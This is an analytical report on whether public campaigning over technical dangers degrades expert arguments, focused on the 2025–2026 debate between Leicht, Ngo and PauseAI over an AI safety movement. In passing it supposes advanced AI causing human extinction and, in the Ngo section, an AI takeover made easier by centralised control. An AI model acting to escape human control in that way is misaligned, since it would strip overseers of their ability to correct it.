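# Does mass public mobilization weaken the arguments of a technical risk field?

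## What the question asks and how each case is judged

The question is whether mass public mobilization over a technical danger worsens the arguments of the field that studies it. A technical risk field consists of the researchers and policy specialists who study a danger that takes expert knowledge to assess, such as nuclear war, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They write mostly for one another and for officials. Mass mobilization means recruiting large numbers of non-specialists to protest, write to politicians, vote or boycott over an issue. When the issue is a technical danger, the field's conclusions reach people who will never read the papers behind them. Campaigners need claims that strangers will remember and act on, but research on risk mostly yields estimates with conditions attached.

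The people now asking this question work on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. For years they dealt almost entirely with companies and governments. In a March 2025 talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the researcher Richard Ngo used environmentalism as a warning of what can go wrong when a cause grows large. That September, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged funders to stay away from popular campaigning in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. Others were already building such a movement. The news site Transformer reported on the split in November 2025 in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and by April 2026 it had published an argument for a broader base, *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people). Then *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page by Irreplaceable,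 asked people to walk out of work and school on 20 October 2026.

### What makes an argument good

Computational linguistics offers a usable definition of a "worse" argument, because researchers who wanted software to grade arguments first had to settle what a good one is. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed theories of argument quality from Aristotle onward and sorted them under three headings: cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. An argument is cogent if its premises are rationally worthy of belief, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to draw it. It is effective if it persuades the audience it addresses. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue under debate in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering objections its author could have foreseen. *Rhetoric, Logic,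 and Dialectic* (2020) applied this scheme to 5,285 real arguments, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

An invented case shows how an argument's cogency and its effectiveness can differ. Seven engineers inspect an old dam and report that if nobody replaces the spillway gates and rainfall follows the wetter of two projections, the chance of a breach within thirty years is between 2 and 10 per cent. Two of them think even 2 per cent is too high. A residents' group prints a leaflet that says "Engineers give dam a one in ten chance of bursting," and by the day of the march the banner reads "The dam will burst."

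The leaflet leaves out both conditions, the thirty-year period, the bottom of the range and the dissenters. The banner also leaves out the probability. Each version is easier to remember than the one before and more likely to bring people into the street, but it has less support from the inspection, which is the only evidence anybody has. Brevity alone doesn't explain the loss of support, because the inspection does support "The dam could burst", which is as short as the banner.

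Outside invented examples, persuasive arguments also tend to be well supported, at least on a first reading of the data that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected. Three trained raters scored 304 short texts from online debate sites for cogency (how well supported the argument is) and effectiveness (how persuasive it is). The two scores correlated at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That result is weaker evidence here than it seems. The same person gave each text both scores, so a general impression of the post could have moved them together. Effectiveness was also the rater's own estimate, and nobody measured whether readers changed their minds. The comparison is between different texts by different people, and at least half of the texts got the lowest score on each measure, perhaps because careless posts tend to do badly on both. Mobilization involves rewriting one argument for a new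 audience, and a correlation across unrelated posts is weak evidence about the effect of doing that.

In the same study, only one of the 304 texts earned a high mark for rebutting counter-arguments. This number is more useful as a baseline. Ordinary public argument hardly ever deals with objections, so a banner that ignores them looks bad beside a research paper but is no worse than most public debate.

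### The claim, the demand and the field's own work

In the dam example, "The dam will burst" is a public claim, which means anything a movement tells the public, such as a slogan, a number or a deadline. What the residents want done is their demand. Either can be wrong when the other is right. A 2 per cent chance of drowning a town may well justify new gates, so "Replace the gates" can be a sound demand even though the claim is exaggerated. "Drain the reservoir" might be a terrible demand even if every figure on the residents' leaflet were correct.

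Two recent AI protests worded their demands very differently. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Robin Sloan (2026) explained that he joined a San Francisco march in July because its demand was precise. It called on each head of a major AI company to commit publicly to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same. Sloan would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The October walkout had a shorter, unconditional demand, "Freeze AI Now". Its page lists eighteen partner organisations, including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, the group behind the conditional demand. Transformer had remarked in April that conditional demands like the July march's "can only rally so many people". The partner list is consistent with that, although Sloan's attendance is a small piece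 of evidence against it.

A demand can also become outdated as the technology changes, even if nobody said anything false. Leicht points out that a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023), or around a fixed threshold of computing power used in training, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. A large membership that has committed itself to a specific request is slow to change it.

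Suppose the engineers inspect a second dam while the campaign over the first is at its height. The campaign might lead them to leave part of the range out of their report, or discourage the two dissenters from speaking up. Any change that public campaigning causes in experts' own research, debate or assessments is feedback into the field. Feedback bears most directly on the question, because the question is about the field's own arguments. An official or a journalist can find the errors in crude slogans by checking them against sound research, but they lose that check if the campaign distorts the research too.

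This kind of damage is also by far the hardest to show. Photographs and petitions record a campaign's slogans and demands, but there is no record of a doubt that a researcher kept to herself, or of a study that nobody proposed because its likely result would have been unwelcome. Fields also change for other reasons, such as new data or new funding, which tend to arrive at the same time as a campaign. The change may even be for the better, since outsiders sometimes ask questions that insiders had stopped asking.

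A commenter under Ngo's talk described what a bad outcome might look like in AI: the field comes to "systematically overestimate the severity of plausible harms", opponents respond by dismissing the harms entirely, and polarisation feeds on itself. That forecast is clear enough to test. Ngo's own examples concern what a movement demanded. He blamed environmentalists for blocking nuclear power, opposing geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and holding up golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, though he asked his audience to take all this at about 80 per cent of the strength with which he put it. Even at full strength, these complaints do not show that climate scientists or plant biologists did worse science because of the movement. That claim needs separate evidence.

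It is also a mistake to blame a movement for claims that experts made first. Leicht treats the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an early sign of how blunt a movement's message would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, are among the field's founders and leaders, and Yudkowsky had published much the same prediction in *Time* in 2023. One can fairly question whether the prediction is well supported. But these two specialists reached it before there was a significant popular movement, so mobilization cannot have given them the idea, and at most gave them a reason to use it as a title.

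### Why a politician might listen to one and not the other

The alternative to mobilization is the inside game, which means seeking policy through experts, officials and company staff without organising the public. In AI, people have done this by taking safety jobs at the leading companies, advising governments from within, or working at think tanks. Transformer credits the approach with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It also notes that these results were fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and by November 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

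Experts offer politicians information about the danger, while movements offer them information about voters. Which of these a politician wants may depend on how many people are following the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research finding that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public ranks low. The paper includes AI among these issues, because most people favour strong regulation when polled but few rank AI near the top of their concerns. In those conditions a well-placed adviser can achieve a good deal, although an official loses no votes by ignoring an expert memorandum. A well-placed lobbyist can also achieve a good deal, and Transformer reported in April 2026 that a pro-industry network of campaign funds had raised more than $75 million.

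A constituency changes that calculation. Here the word means voters organised around an issue whom politicians can see and count, not just a majority in a poll. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape the law. Leicht, on the opposite side of the dispute, explains more exactly why even a small group might count. On Leicht's account, a senator treats the 5,000 people in an anti-AI movement as a sign of a much larger mood, rather than as votes to win. The sign therefore loses its value once the movement looks manufactured, because a paid crowd is little evidence of what everyone else thinks. Both accounts are practitioners' judgements, and neither McCoy nor Leicht has measured how legislators react.

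Crowd size matters on any account of how mobilization affects a field, and crowds at AI protests have been small. Transformer estimated that the San Francisco protest of March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, complained that only a little over 1,000 people had promised to join a planned march on Washington. A politician could reasonably ignore crowds of that size and keep consulting the experts.

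An expert's influence depends on officials continuing to believe what the expert tells them, so exaggerating puts that influence at risk. A crowd's influence depends on its size and on what it seems to reveal about other voters, and neither requires the crowd's claims to be accurate. This difference is a large part of why people suspect that mobilization weakens arguments. It also explains why people who rely on persuading officials directly worry about sharing a name with people who don't.

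### Four questions for each case

Talk of "movements" in general settles little, and a particular campaign can be pinned down by asking the same four things of it:

1. What did experts hold at the time, and how far did they disagree?
2. What did campaigners say, both as public claims and as demands?
3. Did the experts' own work get better or worse?
4. What policy followed, and how much of it did the movement cause?

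The words "at the time" exclude hindsight. A warning that events later contradicted may have been the best reading of the evidence when campaigners gave it, and a guess that proved right was still a guess. Where direct evidence about the experts' own work is scarce, it is a good sign if researchers keep publishing results that embarrass the campaign they sympathise with, or if they lower an alarming estimate while the alarm is still useful. It is a bad sign if dissenters lose their platform, or if researchers keep using a number after its basis has gone.

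It is hard to tell whether protest caused a change in policy, because nobody can see what the government would have done without the marches. An accident or a crisis can produce both the protest and the law, which makes the protest look responsible for the law. Campaigners also have an incentive to claim credit, and ministers to deny that they gave way. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, said that its direct action had not achieved its goals. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, credits the same roadblocks with greatly raising the profile of home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Both verdicts can be true, and choosing between them requires a view about what would have happened without the roadblocks.

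Some evidence helps distinguish a movement's influence from coincidence. Private records show what officials feared, and researchers can compare places that had a campaign with similar places that didn't. If a law contains a feature that only the movement had asked for, coincidence is a weak explanation.

Choosing the cases is also difficult, because people in the AI dispute tend to favour precedents that match their conclusions. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI in Britain, told Transformer that he takes hope from the abolition of the slave trade. Ngo chose environmentalism at its worst. Leicht chose the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which won its single demand but could not rally its supporters behind another. These movements are all famous because they grew large and had lasting effects. The list omits movements that faded away and dangers that a few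 specialists dealt with quietly and that have since been forgotten.

The eight cases that follow share this defect. Five come from earlier disputes: the nuclear freeze, nuclear winter, genetically modified crops, climate change and AIDS. The other three concern AI: the campaign against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the opposition to data centres, and the policy decisions of 2025 and 2026. All eight drew enough attention to leave a long record, which makes them possible to study but also unusual. They can show that campaigning can harm a field's work or leave it unharmed, and how, but counting them cannot show how likely each outcome is for the next field that tries campaigning.

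## The dispute over building an AI safety movement

In September 2025, many voters already favoured regulating AI, although hardly anyone had organised them, and officials still regarded safety specialists as credible. Leicht opposed building a popular movement because he thought it would put both advantages at risk. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI systems, reply that these advantages have produced neither a halt nor strong controls, and that the field still lacks an organised public.

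### Leicht's case against a movement

Most people who want AI regulated want it because they worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, not because of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. A movement has to recruit these people, so its message must fit at least some of their worries. Leicht expects careful policy ideas to give way to very simple claims, though he does not expect organisers to spread blatant falsehoods. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that outreach has centred on catastrophe and that campaigners should open with something else.

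Members also need a definite demand, and Leicht thinks they judge the movement by whether it wins that demand. Leaders who change it look like traitors. But useful policy keeps changing with the technology. For instance, the fixed limit on training that he considers obsolete does less if companies can get the same improvement by letting the finished model compute longer on each question. Rules on transparency or whistleblowers are easier to win, but they are too modest to rally a crowd.

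An AI safety movement would find it harder to correct course than other movements because it cannot measure whether it is reducing extinction risk. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits and show their members that the goal is the same. AI safety campaigners might even celebrate a setback. If a company stopped releasing its strongest models and used them only internally, that would look like restraint, but Leicht thinks it could be counterproductive.

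He expects the movement to be captured by aims other than those it was built for. Leaders who cannot tell members what to do next about extinction risk will lose them to people who can tell them what to do about layoffs. A movement has leverage over politicians because it promises that voters will reward a particular law. If those voters merely want "AI regulation", a senator can earn the same reward with a law that does nothing about extinction. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* contains a harsher version of this objection, that a law passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass a later one aimed at preventing extinction.

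Leicht also fears that real support will look manufactured. He credits spontaneous opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and doubts it would have been as effective if safety donors had cultivated it. Senior officials were already tracing the money behind safety groups and dismissing advice they could link to the main funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) has since reported that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views. A viewer who then writes to a senator may be sincere, but an opponent can still point to the sponsorship.

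The last danger is that experts get blamed for what activists do. Research on protest suggests that a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands, can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart. Leicht thinks the public is unlikely to do so here, because the groups share donors and most outsiders have never heard the experts' version of the argument, so the most visible protest will be their introduction to it. He would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for a real constituency on its own issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse imagery, and he also suggests unions on work and artists on copyright.

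Avoiding some of these dangers makes others more likely. If donors kept a movement strictly on message, it would be harder to capture but easier to dismiss as manufactured. That charge would be hard to make against a movement that angry workers had taken over. One campaign could still suffer from both problems, at different times or in different places.

Leicht's argument also includes very little about research. When he says that experts' credibility is at risk, he means what officials think of them. He does not claim that the experts would start to reason badly.

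### Ngo's warning about scale

Ngo's complaint about environmentalism was part of a larger argument about how a small group's priorities should change as it gains influence. A start-up that fails mostly hurts itself, so its founders can reasonably put growth first. Someone who shapes national AI policy can do as much harm as good, so they should worry about whether their effect is good or bad as well as how large it is. Ngo thought AI safety had reached that level of influence roughly when ChatGPT appeared and governments began holding summits on the subject.

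He described some ways it could go wrong. Blocking open-source models might slow interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because outside researchers need models they can examine internally. Centralising control over AI might make an AI takeover easier. Badly designed rules might hinder the safety techniques they were meant to encourage.

Ngo's warning applies to every kind of influence, including influence gained without a mass movement. One of his examples was the EU's AI Act, which he thought might help to keep Europe from having AI start-ups at all. Insiders were largely responsible for the Act's safety provisions. Leicht claims that large movements find it harder to notice and correct their mistakes. If so, mobilization makes Ngo's warning more pressing. Ngo did not conclude that the field should avoid the public. In an earlier interview, he had criticised the field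 for chasing money and private influence, and said it would do better to inform people openly and earn legitimacy that way.

### PauseAI's case for a constituency

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes gave PauseAI's fullest reply in mid-2026, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a hypothetical case in which a better argument would not have helped. An expert gives an excellent briefing to a Member of the European Parliament, who more or less believes it. She then does nothing, because her government is courting the industry for investment, her colleagues are waiting to see who ends up looking foolish, and her voters write to her about other things.

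In the body of their essay, da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, but asked for more public support. The essay's summary makes a stronger claim, that an unnamed member "could not act without public support". Both versions rest on a single remark, reported by an organisation whose strategy depends on politicians needing public support.

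At the same conference, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. He did so after a meeting with experts that eight members attended, when PauseAI's constituency was still small. This counts against the theory but does not refute it, because a suggestion commits a legislator to much less than a vote does. It does show that briefings can still influence a legislator to some extent.

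Fournes, who used to work in finance, explains politicians' reluctance to act on AI by comparing them to fund managers. Fund managers keep their clients when they lose money along with everyone else, but not when they lose it alone, even if their bet was the better one. Politicians run the same risk when they get ahead of their colleagues on AI, unless a large and respectable crowd supports their position.

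Da Rui and Fournes therefore propose a division of labour in which experts make the technical case and large numbers of supporters give officials an incentive to act on it. They draw on the social movement scholar Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, clumsy letters from constituents are no great problem, because a representative's office counts them and notes how much trouble the writers took. If this works as described, it largely answers the worry about weak arguments, since the public never has to make the technical case and experts never have to simplify it. But it requires officials to keep the experts' case separate from the public campaign, and Leicht predicts that they won't.

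The two sides agree that a movement needs a simple demand. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policy options, and they have chosen a pause secured by a binding international treaty. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back something better if it appeared. Leicht would presumably reply that their members might not. Their demand has one advantage over his examples of obsolete ones, because it isn't tied to a particular model or amount of computing power. Diplomats would eventually have to settle on a threshold, and the problem of obsolescence would then return, though the movement would already have achieved a great deal by then.

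They also concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They argue that AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing to develop it. That may well be right, but it narrows the theory from a rule about politicians in general to a claim about cases where a lot of money is on the other side.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another pro-advocacy essay, gives a different diagnosis. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. If so, few politicians have been persuaded and then failed to act, and the cheapest remedy is more briefings. The essay also estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, which leaves some room to hire more advocates.

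### Do PauseAI's safeguards answer Leicht?

Da Rui and Fournes list capture among the ways their movement could fail, and have designed PauseAI to prevent it. It is a federation of more than fifteen national groups. Each adopts the same mission statement, public positions and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. The central organisation supplies approved messages, handles important press requests and can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. It is still taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. PauseAI avoids party politics and refuses to ally with anyone it expects will encourage violence.

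These rules should control what chapters say fairly well, but they have less effect on why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under the essay, estimated that about half of recruits care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He said that volunteers keep bringing the message back to extinction when they talk to politicians and journalists. A chapter can do that while it is small and its founders run the meetings. If the recruits who care less about extinction ever want a different message, the centre can revoke the chapter's licence, but it will lose the members too.

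PauseAI is recruiting people through these other worries. One of its 2026 campaigns uses fear of unemployment to introduce the discussion of catastrophe, and it organised its London march that February with groups concerned about present-day harms. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of those harms reached the demand for a pause of their own accord at an assembly afterwards. This is the reverse of capture, and it would be a serious problem for Leicht's argument if it happened regularly, but the evidence so far is the organisers' own account of a single event.

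The licence also does not cover PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership. One commenter argued that the public would credit or blame each group for what the other did, despite any disclaimers. Another refused to give money to either while they shared a name, citing personal attacks online by the head of the American group. A PauseAI US employee defended that conduct as confronting people with the moral wrong of building AI. The quarrel looks a lot like the guilt by association that Leicht predicted, even though it arose among people who know the field well enough to tell the organisations apart.

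The list of failures omits the objection about manufactured support. PauseAI's best defence against that objection is probably its small budget, since the group had spent less than $600,000 in about three years and relied mostly on volunteers. But the essay is an appeal for funds. At the highest funding level it describes, about $3.5 million a year, PauseAI would run its first paid campaigns. That money might build a larger constituency but also give officials a reason to discount that support.

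A charter also cannot control how politicians respond to public pressure. One commenter pointed out that this objection applies to every attempt at regulation, including those pursued privately, because an industry can take over a regulator however it was created. Another replied that private negotiations offer fewer openings for this than public campaigns do, but neither had evidence of how many fewer.

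### The inside game has faults of its own

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht credits the method of putting experts in front of leaders with Rishi Sunak's decision to found Britain's AI safety institute, but even he says that its time is over. He also told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

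Insiders were themselves critical of the field's arguments. In interviews from about 2024, described in Transformer, 17 AI safety experts discussed their community's mistakes. Nine complained of too much abstract theory. Alex Turner, for instance, objected to long arguments built on loose analogies that nobody had tried to test. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four said that too many people deferred to a few leading thinkers. Ajeya Cotra added that some groups kept their results secret and so missed criticism that would have improved them.

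These are mostly complaints about cogency, as this report uses the term, and they concern a field that had grown up with very little public campaigning. The lack of public involvement had not kept its reasoning sound. The complaints need some discounting because the interviewer had asked for mistakes. Evan Hubinger also defended the early theoretical work, arguing that no capable general-purpose models had existed to experiment on. Three of the 17 named advocacy for a pause as a mistake.

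A more specific problem is the field's dependence on AI companies. Concern about safety partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five of the experts thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Safety researchers who work at the companies may want their employer to win the race, and their contracts can restrict what they say about it even after they leave. Few campaigners hold shares in AI companies, though they do have incentives to exaggerate.

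Social Change Lab, an outside group, reached a similar conclusion. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described the response from civil society as small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people who work on present harms and people who work on extinction. They wrote that most advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers told Transformer that many technical people underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. But Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expected that passionate newcomers who understood the issue poorly would overwhelm an alliance. He gave data centres' water use as an example.

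The lab's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025) lists what movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political system open to change. AI had little of this in June 2025, when most people seemed to enjoy their new tools more than they feared them. The lab proposed connecting the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition with insiders' warnings about extinction. This would build the kind of broad coalition that Leicht expects to drop extinction as an issue at the first opportunity.

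### Whose decision it is

Some supporters of a movement would want one even if it made the arguments worse. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that if AI might kill everyone, the public should make the major decisions about it, not billionaires or technical experts. This is partly out of distrust, since democratic control exists to check powerful people, including those who know more than voters do. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains creators of AI safety videos, made the point more personally to Transformer. He asked how a field with so few people like him could know what he feels.

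This is a claim about rights, so no historical case can refute it. But if people have a right to decide, they have a right to put jobs and child safety ahead of extinction. In a poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. What Leicht calls capture may therefore be members getting what they want. Campaigners who value a movement only because it might prevent extinction cannot rely on the democratic argument without accepting that outcome.

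The right to decide also entitles people to accurate information. Voters who back a pause because someone told them catastrophe is certain have had less of a say than it appears. So the democratic argument justifies involving the public, but it also means that exaggerating in public is worse than a tactical error.

### How often has protest changed a technology?

Most of this dispute matters only if movements can influence decisions about technology. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) tried to estimate how much influence they have had, using technologies that resembled AI in their commercial or strategic value or in their dangers. For each decision, Harrison estimated its probability with and without the protests and subtracted the second from the first. For example, an influence of 20 percentage points could mean that protest raised the chance of a ban from 50 to 70 per cent.

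| Decision | Estimated influence of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
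| National bans on CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

The ranges look more precise than they are, because they are Harrison's judgement rather than the result of a formula. Harrison spent two to four hours on the history of each case and invited experts to correct the results. The estimates also count public advocacy of any sort as "protest". The high figure for SCoPEx rests largely on timing. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, published a letter against a test flight in Sweden, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put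 the flight on hold. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

Harrison originally defined protest's influence as 100 per cent minus the chance of success without protest, which treated success with protest as certain. A reader pointed out that this would always overstate the influence, since an event that happened might not have been certain to happen, and Harrison changed the definition.

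A bigger difficulty is that somebody restrained a technology in every case chosen, so the table can suggest how much protest contributed to successes but cannot show how often protest succeeds. Even taken at face value, the numbers are fairly modest. The middle of the range exceeds 50 points only for British climate policy, and it is 10 points or less for the international agreements on nuclear arms and CFCs, which are the closest parallels to a pause treaty.

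The table also doesn't measure whether the decisions were wise. Germany's nuclear phase-out counts as a success there, though Ngo would call it a disaster. Evidence that movements have influence supports PauseAI's claim that they matter, but it also gives Leicht and Ngo more reason to worry about what movements ask for.

### What the cases can test

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and earlier movements offer evidence on them.

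- **Persuaded politicians wait for voters.** PauseAI needs this to be common, at least where an industry is on the other side. Officials who privately agreed with the experts and moved only after a campaign began would support it. A strong law that experts won quietly against a rich industry would count against it.
- **Movements cannot change their demands.** Leicht's argument depends heavily on this. A campaign that dropped or rewrote its main demand when the evidence changed, and kept its members, would show that he is too pessimistic.
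- **Popular causes crowd out the original one.** Slogans are a poor guide here. What matters is whether the resulting law dealt with the danger that the experts had described.
- **Officials hold activists against experts.** If Leicht is right, specialists should lose access or trust after a campaign takes up their subject. If da Rui and Fournes are right, officials should become more willing to see them.
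- **Experts reason better without a public campaign.** Hardly anyone in the dispute argues for this directly, although much of the unease about movements seems to assume it. Ben Cottier, one of the 17 experts, came closest when he warned that a heated public debate could pull the field into a race to the bottom. Most of the faults his colleagues described had developed before there was much of a public debate to blame.

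## Why campaigning might weaken or improve arguments, and what experiments show

Public campaigning could weaken experts' arguments if campaigners favour claims that spread easily over well-supported ones, talk mostly to people who agree with them, or find it hard to abandon positions they took publicly. It could improve those arguments if outsiders catch mistakes that experts missed. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, along with the effects of protest on trust and votes, but most of their subjects were members of the public. None of the studies below measured how campaigning affects arguments within a technical field, so anything they imply about experts' work is an inference from how other people behave.

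### Claims that travel well

Much of the evidence about which claims spread comes from Twitter. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, and 24 per cent more for tweets about climate change. For climate change and gun control, the extra retweets came disproportionately from users on the tweeter's political side.

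The kind of emotion that spread varied by topic. Tweets about climate change were shared more when they contained negative words, while positive words made no clear difference. Tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly celebratory, were shared much more when they contained positive words and less when they contained negative ones.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, repeated the analysis on six new collections of tweets and found the effect in only two. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet, and a higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. On its own, the letter count did better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of them. These letters have no plausible effect on sharing, but large collections of online data contain many accidental correlations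 that the usual statistical tests don't rule out.

The original team replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They fixed their method in advance, applied it to 849,266 messages and found a 15 per cent increase in sharing for each moral-emotional word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12 per cent. These results make a fluke less likely, but they are still correlational, which was Burton and colleagues' main objection.

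Experiments address the complaint better, because the researcher decides which wording each person sees. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,498 participants. Adding moral-emotional language to political messages made people more willing to share them, though the experiments measured intentions, not actual sharing. People also saw partisans who shared such messages as less open-minded and less worth talking to across political lines. For a field that needs both parties to listen, that probably matters more than the increased willingness to share.

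A 12 per cent effect could still matter. If the advantage applied each time people passed a message on, one extra word would roughly triple the message's reach over ten rounds (1.12^10 ≈ 3.1), though real sharing is unlikely to be that regular.

None of this work measured whether the messages that spread were less well supported. "Coal smoke is killing children" is more emotional than "particulate emissions raise childhood mortality", but the same evidence supports both. Emotional wording lowers the cogency of what people see only if the emotional versions also tend to exaggerate, like the banner about the dam. They may well do so, but these studies do not test it. The closest evidence from science gives some reason to doubt that alarming messages spread further. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets that mentioned research papers on the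 virus. Each positive emotional word was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, and negative words made no difference.

In *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander argued instead that movements tend to become known for their most disputed examples. He reasoned that people who all agree something is outrageous have little to discuss, so an undisputed case gets little attention. A doubtful case starts a fight, and each side's anger gives the other a reason to reply. His main example was the animal rights group PETA, which offered to pay poor Detroit families' water bills if they stopped eating meat. PETA is far better known than Vegan Outreach, a careful charity with much the same aims. On this account, PETA's leaders are responding sensibly to an incentive, because such campaigns bring them publicity even while ruining their credibility.

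Alexander applied this to two police killings of unarmed black men in 2014. Most white Americans with an opinion sided with the victim in Eric Garner's case and with the officer in Michael Brown's, yet the protests grew around Brown's case. Over the same period, the share of white people confident that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35 to 52 per cent. Support for police body cameras, the protesters' concrete proposal, was already about 80 to 90 per cent and barely changed.

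These examples illustrate his argument well, but he selected them himself rather than sampling campaigns, and he had no way to separate the effect of the controversy from everything else that happened that autumn. Still, if he is right, a movement's most famous claim will be one of its most doubtful, which historical cases can test. Both his argument and the Twitter studies concern public claims, and neither gives a reason to think that researchers did the underlying work badly.

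### Talking with people who agree

Campaign meetings attract people who already support the campaign. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they often end up with a more extreme version of their original view, an effect called group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Residents of liberal Boulder discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions among themselves, and residents of conservative Colorado Springs did the same. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives became more conservative.

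The usual explanation has two parts. A group that leans one way can think of more arguments for that side, so its members mostly hear those. People also want to be in good standing with the group, so they adjust their positions once they learn where everyone else is, even if they hear no new arguments.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to remove both pressures. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and send everyone balanced briefing material. Participants then talk in small mixed groups under a moderator, question experts from opposing sides, and fill in the same private questionnaire before and after. They never vote or try to reach agreement. *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend and gave the questionnaires to a control group of 844 who stayed at home. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan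 Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, found that the parties moved much closer together. For instance, Colorado Politics (2026), citing Fishkin's later book, reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to leave fell from 79 to 40 per cent after discussions that covered the taxes such immigrants pay and their low crime rates.

The result holds beyond one weekend in Dallas. Across 21 deliberative polls, small groups moved towards the nearer extreme on only 45 per cent of the issues they discussed, slightly less often than chance. Even Sunstein (2000), who did much to publicise group polarization, accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the materials they receive. The change may not last, though. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), the Dallas participants eventually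 returned to their old views.

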